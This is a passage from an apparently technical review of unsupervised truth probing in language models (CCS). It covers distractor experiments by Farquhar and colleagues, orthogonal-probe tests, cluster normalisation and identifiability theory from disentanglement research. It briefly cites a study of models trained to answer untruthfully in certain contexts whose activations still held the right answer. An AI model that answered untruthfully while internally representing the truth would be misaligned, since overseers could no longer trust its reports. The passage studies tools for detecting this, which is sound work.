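Marks ran experiments to refute Shah, but the results supported Shah instead, at least for LLaMA-2-13B. To find out where the combinations come from, Marks then shuffled the weights within each part of the model, which destroys what it has learned but preserves many of its statistical properties. A probe could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, but it did no better than 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe that computes only "or" would also score 75%, because "or" matches exclusive-or for three of the four combinations. The exclusive-or in the original model was therefore not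 just an accident of high-dimensional vectors.

In an attempted replication on another model, the exclusive-or probe reached at most 75%. By the same baseline, this is the result one would expect if the model did not represent the exclusive-or at all. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, a commenter found that probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. Another commenter passed artificial data through untrained networks and could read off exclusive-ors only when the input contained many copies of each feature. This may be relevant because language models often store the same information several times.

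One proposed explanation is interference. If a model computes A slightly differently whenever B is present, and always in the same way, a probe can use that small difference to detect the combination. Marks gives most weight to a related idea, that probes add up weak signals from many other features that correlate with the combination. Either explanation would make exclusive-ors easy to detect with labels but not very salient, which fits his finding that "Alice" combined with "not" appeared only on directions with less variation.

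Shah's answer to the problem of numbers is that the effect probably fades as more features are combined. A model with 1,000 features might then represent about 500,000 pairwise exclusive-ors but few combinations of three or more features. CCS would have fewer candidate false solutions than that, because each must include the ending. With only pairwise combinations, each feature of the questions contributes one candidate, so 1,000 features contribute about 1,000. That is far fewer than 2^N but well above the handful that Burns and colleagues hoped for. I would trust these figures only to an order of magnitude, because the evidence for even the pairwise version comes from few models and mostly from simple features, such as the presence of a word.

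### Roger's twenty probes

One can test empirically how many good probes CCS finds by running it repeatedly. Roger did this with UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. He used only datasets on which a linear probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He trained one CCS probe, then a second with its weight vector constrained to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to twenty. The idea came from Nora Belrose.

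Average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds, with an especially small drop on UnifiedQA. For a probe trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Roger concluded that at least twenty directions might represent the model's beliefs. He added that sums of good directions are often good as well, so choosing the right one would take at least twenty bits of information, enough to distinguish about a million options.

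Burns doubted that the twenty probes differed in any way that matters. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many boundaries will separate them. In an example from the discussion, every true text is at (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false text is at (−1, −1, ..., −1). The coordinates are perpendicular to one another, but each classifies every text correctly, so they all produce the same labelling.

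The accuracies support Burns here. If one probe is wrong on 8% of questions and another on 9%, they can disagree on at most 17%, so the first two UnifiedQA probes give the same answer to at least 83% of questions. Two other results of Roger's point the same way:

- Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets (with labels used to choose which side counted as "true"). Truth, or something close to it, must have been so salient there that a random direction often picked it up.
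- Subtracting the mean activation of the false texts from that of the true texts gives a single direction. When Roger removed this direction from the activations, both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%.

Burns took the second result as a sign that these models have only one truth-like feature. I think that goes too far. Roger used the labels to find that direction, and removing all linear information about the labels would bring accuracy down to chance even if other candidate features remained. His experiment does show that CCS kept finding accurate probes when he forced it to search other directions, which is mildly encouraging. But he had chosen datasets on which truth was easy to read, and had not added any distractors. The 17% of questions on which two probes may disagree could also include the questions that people can't answer.

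### Are there only a few truth-like features?

Burns's case for CCS allows for solutions other than truth. He expects a highly capable language model to represent a small number of truth-like features consistently, such as whether a statement is true and whether a human would call it true. If so, a search could list them all, and one to three bits of additional information would usually be enough to pick out truth. He would not be very worried even if it took ten bits, which would mean 1,024 candidate features.

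His reason is that models represent what helps them predict text. For a random question, it helps to work out whether an answer is right and perhaps what people think of it. Working out what Bill Gates in particular would think is rarely worthwhile unless the text mentions him. Burns suggests finding the candidates one at a time, looking each time for a low-loss feature that does not correlate with those already found. This is a better way to count than Roger's because it would count two perpendicular probes with the same answers as one.

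He also thinks the remaining choice may not need labels. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. This would tell those two features apart, but it would not distinguish the model's own view from that of a simulated speaker who is as confident as the model.

One commenter thought that the number of truth-like features could easily exceed 2¹⁰⁰. Suppose a model stores the truth of different groups of facts along separate directions, such as one for climate science and one for economics. A linear probe can add these directions with a plus or minus sign for each. Every choice of signs gives confident, opposite values on every contrast pair, so ten groups would yield 1,024 labellings and a hundred groups about 10³⁰. Another commenter objected that a model can't contain exponentially many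 features because it has a limited number of parameters. Both can be right, since the model needs to store only one direction per group and the probe combines them.

Whether this happens depends on how far a model uses the same direction for truth across topics. Roger found that a single CCS probe trained on all his datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each, which suggests a good deal of sharing. Marks's probes carried over well between speakers but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

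The more serious reply concerns other agents' beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect that even more sophisticated searches will find simulations of what other entities know. These entities could include people whose opinions help a model predict text, and also agents that an advanced system has to plan around, some of them as capable as the system itself. In a discussion of the paper, they describe a system that imagines a near-copy of itself that is wrong about one proposition, in order to reason about what would follow. The copy's beliefs would differ from the system's only on that proposition, and they would satisfy almost any consistency requirement that the system's own beliefs satisfy.

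They acknowledge that they have no solid evidence for this, and that models might store their own knowledge differently from that of others. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides some support for the second possibility. It studied models trained to give untruthful answers in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes fitted to truthful examples also worked well on the untruthful ones, whether or not the probes were trained with labels. These models therefore kept some representation of the right answer even in contexts where they were trained to give a different one. That makes it more plausible that truth is among the candidate features, but it doesn't limit how many others there are.

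The prompt also affects the count. Burns excludes texts that mention a particular person's view from his argument, and Farquhar and his co-authors suspect that some candidate features appear only under particular prompts. A list made with one prompt could therefore be incomplete. Burns also guessed in 2022 that the models of that time represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more, and that a separate feature for the model's own view would emerge only in far more capable systems. If he was right, we can't determine how many candidate features those systems will have by counting them in UnifiedQA or GPT-J.

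## Which solution training finds: the banana/shed and Alice experiments

If its weights could grow without limit, a linear probe could bring the loss close to zero for truth, and equally close for any distractor that the model represents in combination with the answer. Training starts from small random weights and stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss gets that low. At that point, the feature that separates the activations most widely has the lowest loss.

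### Why the most salient feature wins

Suppose that, after normalisation, the two halves of every pair lie at +m and −m along some direction. A probe with weight w along this direction gives them scores of wm and −wm. Its outputs add up to 1, so only the confidence term remains:

loss = σ(−wm)²

Let m be 3 for a distractor and 1 for truth (both numbers are invented). With w = 1, the loss is 0.002 for the distractor and 0.072 for truth. A truth probe would need w = 3 to match the distractor's loss.

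The random start also matters, as a simplified calculation, not taken from a published source, shows. As before, v (±1) represents the distractor and a (±1) the right answer. Suppose the normalised activation is vX + aT for the "Yes" text and −(vX + aT) for the "No" text, where X and T are perpendicular vectors. If x = θ · X and t = θ · T, the score of the "Yes" text is vx + at.

If |x| is even slightly larger than |t| at the start, v alone determines the sign of every score, so even the untrained probe sorts the questions by the distractor. Each training step then makes the probe more confident in the answers it already gives. Every pair changes the weights in the same direction along X, but the changes along T cancel at first, because the right answer matches the probe's answer on half the questions and contradicts it on the other half. Later, the pairs on which the two features disagree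 have less confident outputs and therefore a larger effect, which shrinks t towards zero.

With normally distributed starting weights, the distractor is ahead with probability (2/π) × arctan(|X| / |T|). This is 50% if X and T are equally long, 80% if X is three times as long as T, and 94% if it is ten times as long. Real activations contain many more features, and common optimisers rescale the step for each weight, so actual runs may not match these percentages. But we should expect some CCS runs to find one feature and others to find another, even on the same data.

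Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, has no such random element. Burns and colleagues also proposed a method that applies PCA to the differences between the two halves of each pair and takes the answer from each difference's sign along the top direction. In the example, this method would find the distractor whenever X is longer than T.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* shows why the two methods are related. Let y⁺ and y⁻ be the positions of the two halves along some direction. Normalisation has set the mean of each to zero, so

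variance of (y⁺ − y⁻) = average of [(y⁺)² + (y⁻)²] − 2 × average of [y⁺y⁻]

The first part corresponds to confidence because it grows as the halves move away from zero. The second corresponds to consistency because it is positive when the halves tend to have opposite signs. Halves at +3 and −3 contribute 18 + 18 = 36, halves at +1 and −1 contribute 2 + 2 = 4, and halves at +3 and +3 contribute 18 − 18 = 0.

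Schouten and Bloem measured this pull towards salient directions on film reviews. Probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated directions in such a large space score near 0. Probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no component along the leading directions.

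However, CCS and PCA can find different directions. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after each statement, the PCA method scored 51% on statements about cities, while every CCS run scored at least 98%. Truth was on the second principal component, and the first must have varied a lot without being consistent. So the consistency term excludes some salient directions, and salience determines which of the remaining features CCS finds.

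### Banana and shed

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on three models that are now old: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorted the differences between the halves of each pair into two clusters. A probe trained with labels gave an upper limit. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, not only the one with the lowest CCS loss. As in the original work, they used labels to decide which side of an unsupervised probe counted as "true".

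The first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. Farquhar and colleagues made two prompts from each review, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". They then added "Banana" after the question in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the rest, so both prompts in a pair had the same word.

All three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without the random word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. PCA and k-means sorted the questions by the word instead, and a substantial number of CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. The other CCS runs did not recover the sentiment either, which the two-feature calculation would not predict. They may have found a third feature, such as the combination of sentiment and word, which would give 50% accuracy on both.

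The calculation fits better on DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a short text. The topic lay along the first principal component and the random word along the second. PCA and k-means predicted the topic well, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. The same distractor made PCA fail on another dataset because it was more salient there than the right answer.

T5-11B gave similar but weaker results on the film reviews. On DBpedia, its unsupervised probes stayed near chance even though the probe trained with labels solved the task. A linear probe could therefore read the answer, but it was probably not salient enough to find without labels. The instruction-tuned model was less affected by the random words, although some CCS runs on it still learned them.

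This was a deliberately extreme test. The activation came from the last token, which now belonged to the random word, and this probably made the word about as salient as possible. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a feature.

### Alice's stated opinion

Their second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

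On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time the CCS runs did not split into two groups. The effect appeared in every layer that Farquhar and colleagues tried. Stating Alice's opinion once was enough to produce it in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the instruction-tuned model needed about five mentions, including added sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". Even then, some of its CCS runs predicted Alice's opinion and others predicted the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes the model more robust.

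Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probe may have found something simpler than a representation of what Alice believes. The word "positive" or "negative" occurs once in Alice's opinion and once at the end of the text, and the probe may only detect whether the two words match. Matching gives the same answers as Alice's opinion on every question, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, which makes agreement with her the likelier ending, so a probe for likely endings would give the same answers too. CCS still fails under all of these explanations, because in each one the probe tracks something other than the sentiment. But they weaken the experiment as evidence that models store other people's beliefs as separate truth-like features.

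*Cluster-norm* repeated the test on six smaller models, most of them newer, and found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on the sentiment, but only a few runs tracked Alice's opinion, so most runs evidently found neither feature.

### Alice the anti-capitalist

In the third experiment, the prompt shows how Alice answers other questions but never states her view on the one at hand. For the topic task, it contains three worked examples in which Alice chooses the right topic unless it is "company", in which case she chooses the wrong one because, the prompt explains, she dislikes capitalism. A new text follows with two possible topics. One version of the prompt ends with Alice choosing option 1, and the other ends with her choosing option 2. Half of the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of the probe was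 "true", because including the company texts might have led them to flip a probe that followed Alice and miss the effect.

Nearly half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on the company texts. The same probes did well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, so the split between them is hard to explain if the loss singles out one answer. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic on all the texts.

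It is less clear whether the probes that matched Alice's answers were wrong. The two texts in each pair are claims about what Alice says, and given the examples, it is true that she avoids saying "company". One could argue that these probes classified the claims correctly, while the others classified the topic of the text. On that reading, the experiment shows that CCS does not determine whether a probe classifies the truth of the claim or the topic, which is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on it.

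The result was not robust across models. On T5-11B, the probes mostly learned whether a text was about a company at all, and on the instruction-tuned model they were accurate on both kinds of text. *Cluster-norm* could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. No CCS run on Mistral-7B came close to giving Alice's answers on the company texts, and *Cluster-norm* suggests that a smaller model represents her implied opinion less saliently than Chinchilla does.

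The same models did follow Alice in their own answers. Mistral-7B's accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described her habit, while most of the CCS probes on its activations remained accurate. CCS was meant for cases like this, where the output is wrong but the activations still contain the right answer. The probes remained accurate because the right answer was the more salient feature, as plots of the activations confirm.

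### The wording of the prompt

In the last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted no distractor. They compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the default prompt, they asked whether a given answer was true. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

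On Chinchilla, the two longer prompts gave higher accuracy, especially with PCA and k-means. The results for the two T5 models were less systematic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that instructions to be literal should not affect a method that detects knowledge. Choosing the most accurate prompt also requires labels.

*Cluster-norm* found the TruthfulQA results too variable to interpret and blamed ambiguous questions. It used CommonClaim instead, another set of true and false statements with many traps. These are its average accuracies for Mistral-7B:

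| Method | Default prompt | Literal prompt | Professor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

*Cluster-norm* interprets this as a change in the model's knowledge, because a prompt can lead a model to simulate a better-informed speaker. The first row suggests another explanation. If the default prompt had made the model less knowledgeable, the labelled probe should also have done worse with that prompt, but it recovered the right answers equally well under all three. The longer prompts seem to have made those answers more prominent. That would also explain why PCA, which depends entirely on salience, gained the most.

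### Cluster normalisation

If a salient distractor is causing the problem, one remedy is to remove it before training. *Cluster-norm* does this by grouping pairs with similar averages and normalising each group separately. It forms the groups with HDBSCAN, which doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. The final test uses ordinary normalisation, because the probe should also work on texts that belong to none of the groups.

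| Mistral-7B, film reviews | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Clustering improved CCS substantially in both tests but hardly improved PCA in the second. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, except Phi-2, where clustering made the probes worse on Alice's opinion. Clustering made no difference in the prompt experiment, which had no distractor to remove. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reported stress tests in 2026 and found no appreciable benefit from clustering when a professor's opinion accompanied maths problems. Newer models showed the same general weakness in those stress tests.

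The method depends on pairs in the same cluster having the same distractor value. Suppose a fraction q of the pairs in one cluster have v = +1 and the rest have v = −1. The average of vX in that cluster is (2q − 1)X, and subtracting it leaves 4q(1 − q) of the original variance along X. None of the variance remains if all the pairs have the same value, 36% remains if 90% do, and all of it remains if the cluster is evenly mixed.

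"Banana" and "Shed" form clean clusters because the word appears in both halves of each pair and strongly affects the average. A subtler distractor, such as a slight political slant in the question, might not form clusters. The pairs might instead group by topic or length, with slants evenly mixed in each group, and the distractor would remain at full strength. The researcher would not notice, because finding clusters doesn't show whether they are the relevant ones.

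Cluster normalisation may also remove truth. By the last word, a model may already have computed the right answer from the question, in which case both halves of the pair would contain that information. If it is strong enough to form clusters, normalising each cluster removes it in the same way as it removes "Banana". *Cluster-norm* notes that the method relies on the averages containing no information related to knowledge, and says that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. With cluster normalisation, truth no longer has to be the most salient difference within pairs, but the pairs' averages must differ saliently in every serious distractor and not in truth.

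### Is truth the most salient feature?

Salience can pick out truth only if the model represents truth prominently in the probed layer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that CCS's accuracy varied significantly from layer to layer. Even with the best layer and the better of the two signs, CCS reached only 67% on solutions to maths problems and 63% on TruthfulQA.

Truth must also be more salient than every other consistent feature on the questions that matter, and this is least likely on hard questions. When a model's answer is uncertain, the true and false versions presumably differ less in its activations, while a distractor such as the opinion of the person asking can be just as clear as on easy questions. Truth could then be the most salient feature on easy test questions but not on the questions that people can't answer.

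This failure also occurs in ordinary datasets, which is more worrying than the "Banana" result because nobody planted the distractor. In COPA, the task is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another. Schouten and Bloem ranked directions on this dataset by the second part of the variance formula, −2 × average of [y⁺y⁻], and found that the top direction encoded sentiment. Given "The smoke alarm went off", for instance, it separated "I burnt my dinner" from "I lit a candle" because the first is worse news. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

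Ranking the directions by score offers a partial check without labels. If one direction scores far above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single consistent feature, as they did for a set of product reviews. On COPA two directions stood out, and on other datasets where CCS was unreliable the scores were more evenly spread. Disagreement between random seeds is also a warning sign. Both checks can reveal that there are several candidate features, but neither can show that a single dominant feature is truth. For example, when Alice stated her opinion, the CCS runs on Chinchilla agreed with one another but were wrong about the reviews.

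Schouten and Bloem identified the sentiment direction by reading the examples with the most extreme values. This requires no list of right answers, but a person must be able to recognise the feature and tell it apart from truth. On questions beyond human ability, that person might be unable to distinguish a direction for what experts believe from one for what is true.

Researchers can also plant a distractor. Because they choose its values, they can test, without knowing any right answers, whether a probe follows it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend such modified prompts as sanity checks for new methods. If the probe follows Alice's opinion, it should not be trusted on that dataset. If it ignores her opinion, truth may still be less salient than some untested feature. In a talk on this work, Vikrant Varma suggested studying the model's internal workings for structural differences between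 truth and other features, which would give researchers a basis other than salience for choosing among them.

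## The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement, and how far it applies

Choosing on any basis other than salience requires an assumption about how truth differs from the other features. Image researchers ran into a similar problem before CCS. They wanted a neural network to recover the separate causes of a picture, such as an object's shape, colour and position, without being told what those causes were. This task is called disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if each cause has its own coordinate, so that moving the object changes only the position coordinate.

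Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee disentanglement. Farquhar and colleagues call their own result about CCS analogous, in a single sentence. The comparison needs closer examination because other work has found several ways around the impossibility, including one that uses pairs of observations, which CCS already has.

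### Two causes and a rotation

Suppose that every picture in a collection shows a disc, and that the discs differ only in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. The two causes are independent, and each follows the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. A researcher has the pictures but not the values of z₁ and z₂. Now define two other quantities by rotating the first two through 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

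The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is

(1 / 2π) × exp(−(z₁² + z₂²) / 2)

It depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves distances unchanged:

u₁² + u₂² = ½ [(z₁ + z₂)² + (z₂ − z₁)²] = z₁² + z₂²

So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. If a function g produces the picture from z₁ and z₂, another function can rotate u₁ and u₂ back to z₁ and z₂ and then apply g. Both descriptions produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so we can't tell them apart from the pictures alone, however many we have.

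Yet the causes differ between the two descriptions. A disc with z = (1, 1) has u = (1.41, 0). Dimming it to z = (1, 0) gives u = (0.71, −0.71), so changing only the brightness changes both coordinates of u. A method that recovers size and brightness perfectly is therefore disentangled with respect to z but entangled with respect to u.

Locatello and colleagues extend this to any two or more independent causes with a density. They prove that infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the distribution of the causes unchanged while making each new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. They reduce the general case to the Gaussian one by stretching each cause until its distribution is normal, rotating, and then reversing the stretching. If size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.9) becomes (1.28, 1.28) after stretching, (1.81, 0) after the rotation,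 and (0.97, 0.50) after the stretching is reversed. The point (0.5, 0.9) ends at (0.82, 0.82), so changing only the size again changes both new coordinates.

Statisticians already knew that independent causes are not identifiable after an arbitrary nonlinear transformation, and Locatello and colleagues call their theorem "perhaps unsurprising". They also stress that it only rules out a method that works for every possible data-generating process. Real pictures may have additional structure that a method could exploit, and experiments are needed to find out whether existing methods do so.

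### Choosing a good model without labels

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven image datasets, six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random seeds. All six methods are variants of the variational autoencoder, which pairs a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) with another that reconstructs the image from them. Each variant adds a term to the loss that encourages disentanglement, mostly by pushing the numbers towards statistical independence.

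On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and hyperparameters together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with bad hyperparameters and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good hyperparameters and an unlucky seed.

This is a problem partly because the good runs are hard to recognise. Scoring disentanglement requires the true causes, or at least many labels. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, but found no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing the settings on one dataset, with labels, and using them on another. The table gives the share of trials in which a model with the chosen settings but a different random seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

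| Settings chosen with | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same measure of disentanglement | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Another measure of disentanglement | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing between two models at random would succeed about 50% of the time, so labels from another dataset helped very little. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the work, adds that the measures sometimes differ in what counts as disentangled.

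These experiments used small networks and mostly artificial pictures, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. The difficulty of choosing a run without labels still applies to CCS, where the run with the lowest loss is kept. Choosing by loss can discard runs that failed to find any consistent feature, but it doesn't separate runs that found truth from runs that found a distractor.

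### Assumptions that make the causes identifiable

**Independent causes that are not Gaussian.** The rotation argument depends on the round shape of the Gaussian distribution. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, like two yes/no features. The four possible points are the corners of a square. After a 45-degree rotation, u₁ is 1.41, 0 or −1.41, and whenever it is 1.41, u₂ is 0. The new coordinates are uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a method that looks for independent coordinates can reject them.

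Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that if the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent sources, and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable up to their order and scale, including sign. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) illustrates the idea with photographs. Pixel brightness in a natural image is far from Gaussian, and superimposing several images brings it closer to Gaussian, so one can separate the images by searching for the mixture's least Gaussian components.

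This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because Comon's result requires the mixing to be linear, while the theorem allows nonlinear functions. When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the causes, even if they are far from Gaussian.

**An observed auxiliary variable.** Another solution is to record something else about each observation, such as the time a picture was taken. Suppose that size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 in morning pictures, and the reverse in afternoon pictures. The covariance of the rotated coordinates is then (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5 in the morning and +1.5 in the afternoon. These cancel over the whole day, so only someone who knows when each picture was taken can detect the correlation. Size and brightness are uncorrelated in both groups, which distinguishes them from the rotated coordinates.

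Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, developed this idea into a general method. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a version for variational autoencoders. Their result allows nonlinear mixing, as long as different values of the causes never produce the same noise-free observation. The causes must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. With n causes and k parameters for each distribution, the variable needs at least nk + 1 suitable values. Two causes that each have a changing mean and variance therefore require at least five. Under some further conditions, the method recovers each cause up to order and a transformation of its own scale. However, if the causes are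 Gaussian and only their means shift, the method cannot rule out rotations of the causes.

In a simulation with five causes and 40 time segments, the recovered causes had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that ignored the segments failed. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only with unlimited data. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof. Activations are continuous, so that correction does not affect them directly. But the theorem also assumes that the causes vary continuously, and the answer to a yes/no question has only two possible values.

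**Pairs that share some causes.** Two pictures of the same disc at different brightness differ in z₂ but not z₁, whereas they differ in both u₁ and u₂. Preferring the description with fewer changes per pair therefore distinguishes z from the rotated u. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) used pairs known to share a particular cause, such as photographs of different people wearing the same glasses. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that the researcher need not know which causes a pair shares.

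Their theorem requires the number of changed causes to be known and the set of unchanged causes to vary from pair to pair. For every cause, there must be a nonzero chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. With size, brightness and position, for example, one pair might leave size and brightness unchanged and another size and position, which isolates size. Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs must be disentangled, up to the order of its coordinates and a transformation of each one.

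The method estimates which causes the two pictures share by encoding both and finding the coordinates that differ least. It replaces each of these coordinates with the average of its two values, so the network has to use the remaining coordinates for whatever changed. Across more than 15,000 models and five datasets, this reliably produced disentangled representations, and the researchers didn't need labels to select the good ones. This is strong evidence that the earlier failures came from information missing from the data.

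### Concepts in the activations of language models

The same question now arises for concepts inside language models. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large collection of directions, each meant to correspond to one concept, and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same autoencoder can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random seed changes.

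Their general theorem describes what ambiguity is left. A transformation goes undetected only if it is allowed by both the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and the assumptions about how they produce activations. If the concepts are Gaussian and mixed linearly, both sets of assumptions allow rotations. If the concepts are independent yes/no variables, the assumptions about their distribution rule out a 45-degree rotation, but both sets still allow swapping two concepts or reversing one.

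The usual guarantees for sparse autoencoders require directions that are close to perpendicular and concepts that are rarely present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) questions whether the activations of large language models meet the requirement on directions, because their features are correlated. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one algorithm recovers all the features, but assumes a specific statistical model of the activations. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features that are not sparse enough may shrink or vanish from the reconstruction. This could happen to truth, since half of the texts in a set of contrast pairs are true. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), however, predicts that larger autoencoders recover a growing set of stable features, and reports supporting tests on real models.

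*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the setting of CCS. It uses the difference between the activations of two texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change between these two and two stay the same, but the method has no labels showing which. It learns to reconstruct each difference from as few changes as possible.

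If the model represents concepts linearly and has enough dimensions for all the concepts that vary, reconstruction alone identifies their changes up to an invertible linear mixture. Requiring few changes per pair then identifies them up to order and scale, provided that the pairs are diverse enough. For any two concepts A and B, some pairs must change A but not B, and others B but not A. Even pairs that each change all concepts but one can satisfy this condition, but it fails when two concepts always change together. The theorem also assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, which rules out a strict yes/no concept.

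Real models offer only indirect evidence for such theorems, because nobody has a list of the models' true concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) acknowledges this limitation for its own result that predicting the next word can be enough to learn concepts up to a linear transformation. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) tested its method on word pairs that differ in gender, number, comparison, tense or negation, and found average correlations above 0.86 between the differences within each category. The consistent directions for negation are encouraging, but they are not directions for truth, because a negated statement may be true or false.

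### How close the comparison with CCS is

Rotating the causes leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged, and flipping the two outputs on a contrast pair leaves the CCS loss unchanged. In both cases, many solutions score equally well, so the objective gives no basis for choosing the right one. To that extent, Farquhar and colleagues are right to call the results analogous.

But the proofs work differently. Locatello and colleagues apply one function to an entire continuous distribution, which works because the network that generates the images may be arbitrarily complex and so can always undo the function. The CCS proof instead flips the answers to individual questions. A linear probe reads fixed activations and can't undo an arbitrary transformation of them, so the disentanglement theorem can't be used to show that such a probe will fail.

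The two failures also differ in how much information they lose. Rotating size and brightness loses none, because anyone who knows the angle can reverse the rotation, and a few labelled pictures could reveal the angle. A CCS probe that answers according to a random word may contain no information about the right answers, in which case knowing a few of them would show that the probe is wrong but would not repair it.

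More data may also not help equally in the two kinds of problem. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, studied models in which hidden traits determine a person's answers to p yes/no items. If the distribution of the traits is unrestricted, the parameters are almost never exactly identifiable. But the greatest distance between parameter values that fit equally well shrinks faster than any power of 1/p, so the ambiguity hardly matters when there are many items. It shrinks because all the items depend on the same few traits. In CCS, by contrast, each new question doubles the number of labellings with equal loss.

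The comparison fits the experiments better than the theorem. Farquhar and colleagues write that disentangled representations "seemingly cannot be identified without supervision". This wording closely follows Locatello and colleagues' description of their observations, not their theorem. With both disentanglement methods and unsupervised truth probes, runs that differ only in their random seeds can end at different solutions, and the loss is a poor way to pick the right one.

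### What a contrast pair isolates

The impossibility theorem assumes single, unrelated observations, but CCS uses pairs. Since pairs rescued disentanglement, one might expect them to rescue CCS as well.

They do some of the work, because everything the two texts share cancels. In the simplified model of activations from earlier, the difference that remains after normalisation is

2(vX + aT + avW)

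where a (±1) is the right answer, v (±1) is a distractor such as Alice's opinion, and X, T and W are the directions for the distractor combined with the ending, for truth, and for all three combined. The pair has therefore isolated the appended answer together with everything that the model combines with it, and truth is only one of those combinations.

In every contrast pair, changing "positive" to "negative" at the end of the text changes both whether it is true and whether it agrees with Alice. Joshi and colleagues have to exclude this case, in which two properties always change together. Locatello and colleagues' condition for paired pictures also fails, because every contrast pair changes both properties and holds the same things fixed.

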